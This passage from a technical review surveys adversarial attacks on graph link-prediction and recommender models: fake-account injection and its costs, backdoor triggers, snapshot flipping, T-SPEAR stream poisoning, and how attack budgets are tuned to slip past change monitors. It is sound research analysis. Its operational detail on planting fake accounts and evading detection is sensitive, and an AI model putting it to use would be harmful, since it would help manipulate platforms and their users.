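| One account adds ten edges | 10 | 1 | 8.8 |
| Ten accounts add one edge each | 10 | 10 | 16 |

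Lin and colleagues restricted which nodes their attacker could use against SEAL, but those nodes already existed and the budget still counted edges.

An account budget makes sense when an attacker can follow people for free but must pay for accounts. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), passing the text-message check for a new account on X costs $0.10 on average. At that price, SAVAGE's 58 accounts would cost under $6. At $4.93, the average across platforms in Japan, they would cost about $286. Some purchased verifications fail, and one large provider's worked only 21% of the time for US Facebook accounts. These prices also leave out the work of keeping the accounts from looking fake.

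The weakness of an account budget is that one account can add any number of edges. Trappolini and colleagues give no edge totals, but they report that SAVAGE shifts the degree distribution more than other methods. They accept this because they consider the number of accounts the attacker's main constraint.

*Link-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attack can inject few nodes but add many edges. It describes a backdoor attack, which plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen prediction. The pattern consists of two injected nodes connected to both ends of an unlinked pair, with at most five links. That limit excludes nothing, because four nodes form only six pairs and one of them is the target. The paper's equations add only two nodes to the whole graph, and its poisoning ratio is 0.1. If that means 10% of Cora's 5,429 links, the two nodes could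 need up to about 2,200 edges.

On Cora, the backdoor's optimised pattern made a graph autoencoder predict the chosen link 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a random pattern of the same size. Optimising the pattern made a much larger difference against GIC, a predictor that also clusters nodes, where the rates were 99% and 35%.

A budget can limit both the number of new nodes and the number of edges each one has. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) allows ρ new nodes with at most τ edges each, and so at most ρτ new edges. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) sets the number of new nodes and their maximum degree by rule of thumb, and adds a homophily constraint that keeps new nodes similar to their neighbours.

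Experiments on node classification suggest that the limits on the number of fake nodes and on the edges per fake node both matter. In *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), accuracy fell sharply as the average number of edges per fake node rose from three to ten. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that the number of fake nodes mattered most, followed by the number of edges per node.

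### Fake customers in recommendation lists

Recommending products amounts to predicting edges between customers and items, so shops face a similar attack. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018) attacked a recommender that starts a random walk at each customer and suggests the items the walk visits most. The attacker opens m accounts, each of which gives the target item the top rating and rates up to n other items to resemble a real customer. They measured success by the hit ratio, the share of real customers whose top ten suggestions include the target.

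On Amazon video ratings from 5,073 customers, adding 1% more accounts (about 51, with at most 561 ratings in total) raised the hit ratio of unpopular items from 0.01% to 5.76%. On denser film ratings from 943 people, adding 1% more accounts raised it only from 0 to 0.42%, or about four of the 943 people.

Giving each account more ratings lowered the hit ratio on the film data. One likely reason is that the walk moves from an account to each item in proportion to the rating the account gave it. If an account gives the target 5 stars and ten other items 3.5 each, the walk moves to the target 12.5% of the time. With fifty other items, that falls to 2.8%.

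Fang and colleagues also tested the fake accounts on a matrix factorisation recommender, which learns a list of numbers for each customer and item. On the video data, the accounts raised the hit ratio for randomly chosen items from 0.01% to 41.6%. But fake accounts that rated random items raised it to 41.4%, so the optimisation contributed almost nothing to the transfer.

They then trained a classifier on examples of the same attack to remove fake accounts. On the video data at the 1% level, it missed 22% of the fakes and wrongly removed 7% of real customers. The hit ratio fell from 6.3% to 2.0%, still well above its level before the attack.

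On a platform with a million users, controlling 1% of users takes 10,000 accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the share to 0.05%, or 500 accounts. The fake accounts promote a "trigger" item that real customers are likely to want and buy or click on the target item alongside it, so the recommender learns to associate the two. The attacker needs part of the platform's data to train a surrogate model but doesn't need to know the real one.

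On Amazon book data, the target entered the top 20 for 0.38% of real customers with 0.05% fake accounts and for 1.14% with 0.1%. The closest competing attack got no hits at either level. Mao and colleagues caution that a small number of accounts doesn't by itself make an attack hard to detect.

### Getting the recommender to propose the link

New accounts still have to connect to real ones, and on many platforms the other person must agree. *A Low-cost, High-impact Node Injection Approach for Attacking Social Network Alignment* (2023) assumes that many users readily accept requests from strangers. In *LiSA*, the attacker sends no requests but injects a small group of fake nodes, linked only to one another and designed so that the platform's link recommender suggests them to the victim. If the victim accepts a suggestion, the new neighbours also mislead a model that classifies users.

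The attacker sees the whole graph and some node labels but not the platform's models. The budget is five fake nodes per victim, with a fixed number of edges among them and no edges to the original graph. The attack would therefore use none of an edge budget that counted only changes touching real accounts. The fake nodes' features and degrees must also resemble those of real nodes.

The attack uses a graph autoencoder as its surrogate recommender, so it tries to give the fake nodes vectors similar to the victim's. It retrains the surrogates on the altered graph, then alternates between moving the fake nodes' features along the gradient and swapping edges within the group, adding one edge for each it removes. Most of the effect came from the feature changes, and changing the edges alone had no effect.

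The experiments took 1,000 random victims per graph, attacked them one at a time and assumed that each would link to the three highest-scoring nodes. An attack succeeded if at least one of the three was fake. If the recommender chose three nodes at random on Cora, this would happen about 0.6% of the time. The alternative in the table copies the victim's whole two-hop neighbourhood and adds noise to the features:

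| Graph | Nodes | Autoencoder: five nodes | Autoencoder: copied neighbourhood | Variational autoencoder: five nodes | Variational autoencoder: copied neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 52.3% | 13.3% | 44.6% | 29.9% |
| Photo (co-purchases) | 7,650 | 31.0% | 30.5% | 25.2% | 40.7% |
| Computers (co-purchases) | 13,752 | 34.0% | 45.3% | 32.9% | 48.8% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 82.3% | 61.8% | 77.3% | 64.1% |
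| PagePage (Facebook pages) | 22,470 | 50.4% | 27.4% | 42.4% | 50.0% |

Repeating the test with a different user classifier shouldn't affect the recommender, but it moved the five-node results by up to seven points, so smaller gaps mean little. On the two dense co-purchase graphs, copying often got more suggestions than the optimised group. But for each victim it needed fake nodes equal to more than 10% of the graph, over 1,300 on Computers. Using more than five optimised nodes didn't help, and on Photo the success rate fell as the group grew, then levelled off.

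These rates measure how often the recommender makes the suggestion, and real users ignore many suggestions. If a Pubmed victim accepted each suggestion with 10% probability, and only one of the three were fake, the 82% rate would fall to about 8%.

Changing the model is also a mild test of transfer, because a variational autoencoder is similar to the surrogate. The attack depends on a recommender that suggests unconnected users with similar profiles, so it would fail against other predictors in this literature. Common neighbours, Jaccard and resource allocation all score the fake nodes at zero, because an isolated group shares no neighbours with the victim. The Katz index does too, because no walk connects them to the victim.

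## Attacking graphs recorded as a series of snapshots

The attacks described so far all change one fixed graph. Most social and communication networks keep changing, so an attacker who wants to spoil a link forecast has to choose when to add or delete an edge as well as where.

Evolving networks are often recorded as discrete-time dynamic graphs. Budi and Amagasa, in *Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs*, define such a graph as an ordered sequence of snapshots, each with its own adjacency matrix. In an email network, one snapshot might cover three weeks and link each pair of people who exchanged email in that time, without keeping the order of the emails. Other datasets keep the exact time of every interaction, like the streams that Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) poison in *LoReTTA*.

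### How a predictor reads past snapshots

The predictor takes the last few snapshots and scores every pair of nodes for a link in the next one. It needs one part that processes the edges within a snapshot and another that carries information from one snapshot to the next. DyGCN, for example, applies a GCN to each snapshot and passes the outputs in time order to an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a memory at every step. A final layer scores each pair, and a score above 0.5 counts as a predicted link.

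Other models combine the two parts differently. EvolveGCN uses a recurrent network to update the GCN's weights between snapshots, GC-LSTM places the GCN inside the LSTM, and DySAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour and each snapshot.

A flip now means changing one edge in one snapshot, so erasing a friendship from ten snapshots takes ten flips.

### Rewiring one node's history

*Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack meant to hide a future link from a trained predictor called DDNE. DDNE forecasts the links of node i from i's row of the adjacency matrix in every past snapshot, which it processes once forwards and once backwards in time. The forecast for i and j therefore depends only on i's own past links, so the attacker needs to change only those. In an email network of 151 employees with two past snapshots,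 that leaves about 300 entries to consider.

The attacker has the model's parameters and computes the gradient of the target link's score with respect to each entry, much as the iterative gradient attack does on a static graph. The attack then flips the five entries with the largest gradients in each snapshot, one at a time, and reruns DDNE on each result. A flip adds an absent edge or deletes an existing one, regardless of the gradient's sign, because the sign can be wrong.

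The search can then continue in two ways. Greedy search keeps the flip that lowers the probability most, recomputes the gradients and repeats, up to a budget of ten flips. With two snapshots, this takes about 100 runs of the model. Traversal search keeps every candidate and branches from each, which would give ten billion candidates after ten rounds.

In the journal version, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested both on six networks. The table covers the 100 links in each network that DDNE predicted most confidently. The plain gradient attack flips the entry with the largest gradient without testing alternatives:

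| Network | Nodes | Random flips | Plain gradient | Greedy | Traversal | Average flips, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw (company email) | 151 | 0% | 86% | 95% | 97% | 7.3 |
| DNC (party email) | 1,891 | 0% | 83% | 91% | 91% | 5.5 |
| LKML (Linux mailing list) | 2,210 | 0% | 68% | 77% | 77% | 5.3 |
| Enron (company email) | 2,628 | 2% | 77% | 82% | 83% | 4.7 |
| Wiki (messages) | 46,300 | 0% | 79% | 88% | 88% | 4.7 |
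| Flickr (friendships) | 74,927 | 0% | 64% | 72% | 72% | 5.1 |

The averages count each failed attack as ten flips. Successful greedy attacks alone averaged about 7.2 flips on Radoslaw and 3.2 on Flickr. Ten flips are negligible compared with Flickr's 90,100 links, but the average user in this dataset has only two links.

Chen and colleagues credit their attack's lead of five to nine points over the plain gradient attack to its use of temporal information. But their attack also reruns the model to check each candidate, which the plain gradient attack does not do, and that check could account for some or all of the lead.

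Traversal rarely did much better than greedy search, although it hid 82% of one group of Wiki links, compared with 70% for greedy search. In one example from the Radoslaw dataset, seven flips lowered a link's probability from 0.81 to 0.19 with traversal and to 0.16 with greedy search. A complete traversal would include the greedy route and do at least as well, so the search was probably pruned or stopped early.

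The two versions of the paper report opposite results on whether a longer history protects the predictor. In the 2019 version, the attack was weaker when DDNE read four snapshots instead of two. In the 2021 version, which added a layer to DDNE, the attack was stronger with a longer history, though it also needed more flips.

Deleting links is often harder than adding them, so Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that only adds links. They describe the loss in effectiveness as slight. On the Radoslaw dataset, the attack still hid all of the most confidently predicted links, though it needed five flips on average, compared with 2.7 for the unrestricted attack. But on the busiest links in the Enron dataset, the success rate fell from 86% to 20%.

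They also applied the greedy attack to transfers between 2,866 addresses on the Ethereum blockchain, divided into five monthly snapshots, and hid 81% of the targets with 5.6 flips on average. They suggest that someone planning a discreet payment could make a few other transfers first. But an account holder can't delete a recorded transfer or add one to a past month, so a real user's success rate would probably be lower.

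### Learning an attack from queries

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020) carried out a black-box attack on DyGCN in *Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*. Their attacker submits altered snapshots and sees the predicted graph. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding the actions that work.

The attack first picks out the 30% of nodes with the highest average degree, which the paper calls popular, and the 30% with the lowest, which it calls neglected. The state, meaning what the policy gets to see, is one number per selected node. For a popular node it is

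$$0.8\times(\text{popular neighbours})+0.2\times\frac{\text{degree}}{\text{number of nodes}}$$

and neglected nodes get the same formula with neglected neighbours. An action deletes one edge between two popular nodes and adds one between two neglected nodes, so the number of edges stays the same. If the number of wrongly predicted links goes up, the reward is the fall in the F1 score. Otherwise the reward is −10 when the attack covers all ten snapshots, as it does by default.

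The budget is 2% of the edges in each snapshot. The policy learned on five earlier sequences of snapshots, and the table gives DyGCN's average F1 score on five later ones:

| Network | Clean | Random flips anywhere | Random flips among the selected nodes | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haggle (contacts between people) | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.832 |
| Hypertext (conference attendees) | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.536 | 0.465 |
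| Trapping (voles caught in shared traps) | 0.650 | 0.551 | 0.502 | 0.354 |

The 45% fall on Trapping is the most striking result and the hardest to trust. The network has 4,600 edges over 30 snapshots, an average of about 153 each, so the budget is about three flips per snapshot, or one action. Random flips on the same budget cut the score by 15%, which suggests that DyGCN's forecasts on this network were already fragile.

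Li et al. report that the learned attack needs millions of queries. When they limited it to between 3,755 and 5,000 queries, it did better than random flips in only three of nine model and network pairings, and in two of those the difference in F1 was below 0.002. On the Haggle network with the HTGN model, random flips lowered F1 from 0.975 to 0.808, while the learned attack lowered it only to 0.960.

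They attribute the problem to the state, which hardly changes because one action alters the degrees of at most four nodes. The policy therefore receives nearly the same state repeatedly, usually followed by a large penalty, and shifts to extreme actions. In one run, it ended up selecting a link from a node to itself. The size of the penalty probably made this worse, since a useless action loses 10 and no action can earn more than 1.

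Li et al. replaced the state with one that a recurrent network learns from the whole sequence, and trained a single attacker on ten sequences at once to pool its queries. This version beat random flips in all nine pairings of model and dataset, and lowered F1 to 0.742 for HTGN on Haggle.

It also used a larger budget than the stated 2% suggests. The 2% is a share of all possible node pairs, which gives 751 actions on Haggle. Each action adds one edge and deletes another in every snapshot, so each snapshot gets 1,502 flips, equal to about 12% of the 12,584 edges listed as Haggle's average.

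Both attacks also need the true next snapshot to compute the reward. Fan et al. train on earlier sequences, so an attacker could have obtained those snapshots by waiting. Li et al. train on the sequences under attack, so their attacker already knows the future links that the model is meant to predict.

### A budget tied to the graph's own changes

A budget for the whole sequence allows an attacker to spend every flip in one snapshot. That creates a spike, which someone watching the network might notice. In 2023, Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues, in *Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*, proposed a separate limit for each snapshot, set by how much the graph itself had just changed:

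$$\lVert A'_t-A_t\rVert_1\le\varepsilon\,\lVert A_t-A_{t-1}\rVert_1\qquad\text{for } 1<t<T$$

A_t is the clean snapshot at time t, A′_t is the attacked one, and the double bars give the number of entries that differ. T is the snapshot to forecast. The first snapshot has no predecessor, so its allowance is the smallest one given to any later snapshot. Both matrices on the right are clean, so the attacker can't get a bigger allowance by tampering with earlier snapshots.

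Suppose a graph has 10,000 edges, and the attacker may make up to ε = 0.5 flips for each edge that changed since the last snapshot. If 100 edges changed, the attacker may make 50 flips, and if only 10 changed, five. A budget of 1% of the edges for the whole sequence would allow 100 flips in the snapshot with 10 changes, which would then show 110 changes instead of 10.

Sharma and colleagues find the flips with projected gradient descent, as Sun, Tang and colleagues did against DeepWalk. They give a value to every possible flip in every snapshot. After each round, they bring each snapshot back within its own allowance by subtracting the same amount from all its values, then setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, if three flips have values of 1, 0.7 and 0.3 and the allowance is one flip, subtracting 0.35 leaves 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 1.

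After 50 rounds, the method treats the values as probabilities, draws several sets of flips and keeps the most damaging set that satisfies the limit. Because each snapshot has its own projection, the attack can't carry unused flips over from a quiet period to a busy one.

The tests were white-box evasion attacks on one link at a time, and the attacker could flip only edges at the link's two nodes. Sharma and colleagues drew three sets of 100 true links and 100 absent pairs. The table gives the results at ε = 0.5. The last column records whether a statistical test could tell the clean and attacked graphs apart by how far the node embeddings moved between snapshots:

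| Network | Model | Clean AUC | Fall in AUC | Embedding shift detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw | DySAT | 0.74 | 47% | No |
| Radoslaw | EvolveGCN | 0.74 | 92% | Yes |
| Radoslaw | GC-LSTM | 0.81 | 53% | Yes |
| UCI (student messages) | DySAT | 0.95 | 4% | No |
| UCI | EvolveGCN | 0.87 | 96% | Yes |
| UCI | GC-LSTM | 0.97 | 16% | Yes |
| Reddit (links between forums) | DySAT | 0.95 | 23% | No |
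| Reddit | EvolveGCN | 0.94 | 79% | Yes |
| Reddit | GC-LSTM | 0.94 | 16% | No |

As in the attack on SEAL, the AUC covers only the targeted pairs, not the model's other forecasts. The attacker also always used the gradients of the model being attacked, so the results don't show whether the same flips would work against other models.

Under the same limit, projected gradient descent beat a version of the greedy time-aware attack in every pairing of model and dataset except GC-LSTM on Reddit. The greedy attack was often no better than random flips. The comparison slightly favours projected gradient descent, because Sharma and colleagues stopped the greedy search after 300 seconds per target.

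All these attacks alter past snapshots. Sharma and colleagues also tested an online version, in which the attacker must alter each snapshot as it arrives, without seeing later ones, and can't revise it afterwards. This is closer to what a user of a live network could do. The online version was often nearly as effective as the original attack, but it worked poorly against DySAT on Radoslaw and GC-LSTM on Reddit.

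In 2026, Budi and Amagasa compared the methods under a simple budget of 5 to 50 edges for the whole sequence, poisoning the snapshots before training. With 50 edges on Radoslaw, projected gradient descent cut EvolveGCN's AUC by about 54%, compared with 19% for the greedy attack and 10% for random flips. Their own variant, which favours early snapshots because changes there pass through more of the model's updates, cut it by 60%. On Reddit, favouring early snapshots weakened the attack. The gradients pointed to late snapshots, and 51% of the variant's flips were in a single snapshot. The limit of Sharma and colleagues rules out this kind of concentration.

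### What a monitor would notice

A limit proportional to the graph's own change allows ten times as many flips in a snapshot with 100 changes as in one with 10. Whether the extra flips stay hidden depends on how the monitor decides what is unusual. The table assumes ε = 0.5, a previous snapshot that nobody has altered, and flips that all add to the visible change:

| | Quiet snapshot | Busy snapshot |
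|---|---|---|
| Real changes | 10 | 100 |
| Flips allowed | 5 | 50 |
| Changes the monitor sees | 15 | 150 |
| Flips that would fit under a fixed alarm at 120 | 110 | 20 |
| Excess in standard deviations, if changes arrive at random | 1.6 | 5 |

Traditional monitors raise an alarm when the difference between consecutive snapshots passes a fixed threshold. If that threshold is 120, the attacker could make the most changes undetected in the quiet snapshot, but the limit allows only five flips there. In the busy snapshot, using the full allowance would trigger the alarm.

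A monitor given the expected number of changes at each moment would measure a 50% excess in both cases, and the limit is based on this percentage. But larger counts vary less relative to their size. If changes arrive independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process), a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10, so 50 extra changes would stand out. A count that averages 10 varies by about three, so five extra could easily be chance. Real networks often vary more than that, which would make an attack harder to detect.

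The snapshot after a busy one is a bigger problem for the attacker. Suppose the graph changes by 100 edges and then by 10, and the attacker makes all 50 permitted flips in the busy snapshot. Only five flips are allowed in the next one, so at least 45 of the 50 must be undone, and a monitor counts each reversal as a change. It would count between 35 and 65 changes where the clean graph had 10. The attacker can avoid this only by leaving much of the busy snapshot's allowance unused.

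Sharma and colleagues prove bounds on the average change across the sequence, but their upper bound includes twice the average number of edges, and two snapshots could hardly differ by more than that anyway. The triangle inequality gives a more useful bound, which is that the average change can grow by a factor of at most 1 + 2ε. At ε = 0.5 the average change can double, and it can still hide a spike in one snapshot.

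Their own experiments tested two embedding-based detectors. The first, DynGem, measures how far embeddings move between snapshots, and this test produced the last column of the earlier table. Across all values of ε, the clean and attacked graphs differed significantly in 40 of 117 cases. At ε = 0.5, the four most damaging attacks were all detectable. Against EvolveGCN, the shift became detectable once ε reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the network.

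The second detector, NetWalk, flags edges whose embeddings lie far from any cluster of normal edges. It separated clean from attacked graphs in only five cases, four of them involving EvolveGCN on Radoslaw. In both tests, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the attack is hidden, because the test compares averages over many values, while a real monitor needs only one suspicious snapshot to detect an attack. Sharma and colleagues also concede that their limit may not hide an attack from detectors that track how often interactions occur.

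## Injecting interactions into a continuous stream with T-SPEAR

Newer predictors use a record of every interaction and its exact time instead of snapshots. In *Spear and Shield*, Lee, Lee and Shin (2023) poisoned such records with T-SPEAR, which adds fake interactions before the operator trains the predictor.

### Graphs as streams of interactions

A continuous-time dynamic graph is a time-ordered list of events. *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs* (Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) allows events that add, delete or change nodes and edges, but T-SPEAR deals only with interactions. Each interaction is a triple (u, v, t), meaning that nodes u and v interacted at time t. If a user edits the same Wikipedia page five times, the list has five entries for that pair.

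A temporal graph neural network (TGNN) uses the events before time t to estimate whether nodes u and v will interact at t. It computes a vector for each node, and a small classifier turns the two vectors into an edge score $\hat y_{uvt}$ between 0 and 1. The network is trained to give high scores to the interactions in the list and low scores to random pairs, so it is also trained to give high scores to any fake interactions in the list.

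### Node memory and the four predictors

The main target, TGN, is the model that Rossi and colleagues introduced. It keeps a memory for each node, a vector that summarises the node's past interactions. When u interacts with v, TGN builds a message and uses it to update u's memory:

$$m_u(t)=\big[s_u(t^-)\,\Vert\,s_v(t^-)\,\Vert\,\Phi(t-t_u^-)\,\Vert\,e_{uv}\big],\qquad s_u(t)=\mathrm{GRU}\big(s_u(t^-),\,m_u(t)\big)$$

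Here $s_u(t^-)$ is u's memory just before the interaction, and ‖ joins vectors end to end. Φ encodes the time since u's last interaction, and $e_{uv}$ holds the interaction's features, such as numbers describing the text of an edit. The GRU is a recurrent network that blends the old memory with the message in learned proportions. TGN updates v's memory in the same way.

To make a prediction, TGN combines u's memory with the memories of u's recent neighbours using attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the neighbours' vectors and on how long ago each interaction happened. A node's memory keeps changing after training because every new interaction updates it.

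The other three predictors work differently:

- JODIE, from *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks* (2019), also keeps a memory, using one recurrent network for users and another for items. It does not consult a node's neighbours when it makes a prediction. It only adjusts the node's memory for the time since the last interaction.
- TGAT, from *Inductive Representation Learning on Temporal Graphs* (2020), has no memory. *Between Linear and Sinusoidal* (2025) describes one of its layers. Each past neighbour supplies its vector and an encoding of the time elapsed, and attention combines them. A second layer brings in the neighbours' neighbours.
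- DySAT, from *Dynamic Graph Representation Learning via Self-Attention Networks* (2018), is the snapshot predictor already described, and it has no memory either. For most graphs, Lee and colleagues cut the stream into snapshots of 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours.

### Choosing the least likely interactions

The attacker can see the whole stream but does not know the predictor's architecture or weights. The attacker trains a TGN on the stream as a surrogate and uses its edge scores to find pairs of nodes that are unlikely to interact. Lee and colleagues reason that such pairs are the most likely to corrupt what a model learns about how the graph evolves.

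In the simplest version, the attacker draws a time $\tilde t$, takes the nodes from the last W interactions before it, and scores every pair of them. The pair with the lowest score becomes the fake interaction:

$$(\tilde u,\tilde v)=\arg\min_{u\ne v}\ \hat y_{uv\tilde t}$$

Scoring node pairs separately for every fake interaction would take too long on a large graph, so T-SPEAR works through the stream in batches of 600 real interactions. At a perturbation rate of 0.3, it adds 180 fake interactions to each batch. It scores all pairs among the nodes of the previous batch, which on Wikipedia means up to 600 users and 600 pages, or 360,000 pairs.

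Taking the 180 lowest scores directly causes a problem, because a few nodes tend to account for most of them. The damage would stay concentrated on those nodes, and their sudden rise in degree would be easy to spot. Suppose three users and three pages have these scores, and the attacker wants three fake edits:

| | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
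| Cara | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The three lowest scores all belong to Ann. T-SPEAR instead looks for a one-to-one matching of users to pages with the lowest total score. Here it pairs Ann with page 2, Ben with page 3 and Cara with page 1, for a total of 0.29. This is the assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly. With $x_{uv}=1$ for a chosen pair and 0 for the rest, T-SPEAR minimises

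$$\sum_{u}\sum_{v}\hat y_{uv}\,x_{uv}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_v x_{uv}=\sum_v x_{vu}=1$$

When one matching has too few pairs, T-SPEAR removes the chosen pairs, solves the matching problem again and adds the new matching to a pool. It then selects the 180 lowest-scoring pairs from the pool and assigns each a random time from those drawn for the batch. On a graph of students and 97 course units, a matching holds at most 97 pairs, so the attack needs at least two rounds to reach 180.

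N rounds limit each node to N fake interactions per batch when the two ends of an interaction are of different kinds, such as users and pages. In a network of people, the equations let each person appear once as u and once as v in every round, so the limit is 2N rather than the N that Lee and colleagues state.

### Four constraints on the fakes

T-SPEAR has a perturbation budget and three further unnoticeability constraints. The budget limits the number of fakes to a share p of the number of real interactions:

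$$|\tilde E|\le\Delta=\lfloor p\,|E|\rfloor$$

The timing constraint requires $\tilde t\sim P_t(E)$, where $P_t(E)$ is a smoothed estimate of how the real interactions are spread over time. Busy hours therefore get more fakes than quiet ones. The third constraint requires both ends of a fake to have been active recently. If the fake falls between the i-th and the next interaction, then

$$\tilde u,\tilde v\in\{u_{i-W+1},v_{i-W+1},\dots,u_i,v_i\},\qquad W=1200$$

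Batches of 600 keep to this rule, because a fake in one batch uses only nodes from the batch before. The fourth constraint caps the number of fakes per node in each batch at

$$N=\Big\lceil\frac{K}{E_{\max}}\Big\rceil$$

where K is the number of fakes in the batch and $E_{\max}$ is the largest number of pairs that can be formed without using any node twice. If interactions arrived at a steady rate, the rules would allow the following at p = 0.3:

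| Graph | What an interaction is | Real interactions | Fakes allowed | Time spanned by 1,200 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | A user edits a page | 157,474 | 47,242 | 6 hours |
| MOOC | A student opens a course unit | 411,749 | 123,524 | 2 hours |
| UCI | A student messages another | 59,835 | 17,950 | 4 days |
| Bitcoin-OTC | A trader rates another | 35,592 | 10,677 | 2 months |

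A node counts as recently active if it took part in one of the last 1,200 interactions, which could reach back two hours in one graph and two months in another. The cap on fake interactions per node, N, is also weaker than it sounds, because Lee and colleagues set it to the smallest value that lets the attacker use the whole budget. N rises with the budget, so the cap spreads the fake interactions across nodes without reducing their total.

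The timing constraint prevents spikes, as the per-snapshot limits on dynamic graphs were meant to do, but the total number of interactions still rises by 30%. If the attack covers the whole record, a monitor has no clean period to compare it with. If the attack starts partway through, the volume would jump by 30% and stay there.

T-SPEAR's constraints do not restrict who creates the fake interactions. Each fake interaction joins two existing nodes, so on Wikipedia the attacker would have to make edits from other people's accounts. In a payment network, the attacker could send money to strangers but could not make them pay each other. SAVAGE, by contrast, changes only whom the attacker's own accounts follow.

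### How much damage it did

Lee and colleagues measured MRR against 100 random alternatives and multiplied it by 100. Each cell gives the clean score, the score after random insertions and the score after T-SPEAR, all at p = 0.3. The random insertions obey the same four constraints. The last row, worked out from these scores, gives the average percentage fall over the four graphs, for random insertions and then for T-SPEAR:

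| Graph | TGN | JODIE | TGAT | DySAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 / 66.0 / 60.0 | 63.2 / 36.3 / 33.8 | 57.0 / 41.4 / 40.7 | 66.6 / 63.0 / 62.0 |
| MOOC | 61.8 / 55.4 / 48.2 | 37.4 / 23.8 / 22.8 | 11.8 / 10.2 / 9.3 | 18.4 / 14.5 / 14.3 |
| UCI | 44.2 / 42.5 / 41.6 | 24.9 / 21.9 / 21.7 | 16.3 / 15.5 / 14.6 | 71.3 / 65.3 / 64.7 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 48.3 / 48.0 / 45.2 | 34.6 / 31.4 / 28.9 | 21.8 / 18.6 / 17.1 | 84.7 / 79.0 / 78.8 |
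| Average fall | 8.2% / 14.9% | 25.1% / 28.7% | 15.1% / 20.4% | 10.4% / 11.4% |

Across all 16 pairings, T-SPEAR lowered MRR by 18.9% and random insertion lowered it by 14.7%, so most of the damage comes from the number of fake interactions rather than how they are chosen. On Wikipedia, random fakes account for 14.5 of the 20.5 points that TGN lost. According to Pal and colleagues, Wikipedia's users mostly stick to their own subject areas, so a random user paired with a random page rarely looks like a real edit.

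T-SPEAR's advantage over random insertion is smaller at lower budgets. With 10% fake edits on Wikipedia (about 15,700), TGN scored 71.0 under T-SPEAR and 73.2 under random insertion. At 20%, the scores were 63.7 and 68.3.

The attack made all four predictors worse, but the surrogate's choices help mainly against TGN, the model it imitates. Against DySAT, T-SPEAR did only one percentage point more damage than random insertion on average. Lee and colleagues also varied the size of the surrogate's vectors from half to four times that of the victim's and found that the attack still worked well. The surrogate and victim were both TGN in this test, so it covers an attacker who has the right kind of model but gets a setting wrong.

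Simple rules that need no surrogate came close to T-SPEAR. Joining the pair of nodes with the fewest neighbours between them lowered MRR by 16.3% on average, and joining the pair with the lowest PageRank lowered it by 16.4%. Lee and colleagues describe T-SPEAR as consistently better than the baselines, but in five of the 16 pairings a simple rule did more damage. T-SPEAR also takes longer to run. Pal and colleagues timed it at 72 minutes on Wikipedia and two hours on MOOC.

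The damage looks smaller when measured by hit rate, the share of true interactions that rank in the top ten. Hit rate fell by 13.3% on average under T-SPEAR and by 10.1% under random insertion. On Bitcoin-OTC, TGN's hit rate fell only from 66.9 to 66.6, while its MRR dropped by three points. The fake interactions there mostly pushed true ones down within the top ten, which would matter much more to a site that shows one suggestion than to one that shows ten.

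### Fakes in the test period

T-SPEAR is called a poisoning attack, but it changes more than the training data. Lee and colleagues split each stream by time, with the first 70% for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing, and added fake interactions to all three parts. On Wikipedia, about 14,000 of the 47,242 fakes fall after the training period.

Fakes in the test period act as an evasion attack. The test measures only the model's ranking of real interactions, but the fakes still enter its input and update its memories just before it makes predictions. Fakes in the validation period count as true interactions when the operator chooses which version of the model to keep, so the choice favours models that predict fakes.

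Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MemFreezing*, object that T-SPEAR and the attacks on snapshots assume complete knowledge of the graph. An attacker who has watched the whole stream can't go back and insert fakes at the best moments. The objection applies most strongly to training the surrogate, which uses the full record. The selection step needs much less data because it scores only nodes from the previous batch. An attacker could train a surrogate on past data and insert fakes as the stream arrives, with only an estimate of when interactions will occur. Lee and colleagues did not test this version of the attack.

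Pal and colleagues reran T-SPEAR with fakes only in the training data. The table compares the results on Wikipedia, again at p = 0.3:

| Predictor | Fakes everywhere: random | Fakes everywhere: T-SPEAR | Training data only: random | Training data only: T-SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN | 66.0 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| JODIE | 36.3 | 33.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| TGAT | 41.4 | 40.7 | 44.9 | 43.8 |
| DySAT | 63.0 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.5 |

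When the test period was clean, T-SPEAR did exactly as much damage to TGN as random insertion. Across the rerun's 14 pairings of predictor and graph, the predictor scored lower under T-SPEAR than under random insertion in six, higher in five and the same in three. The surrogate seems to help very little unless the attacker can also change the data the model uses to make its predictions.

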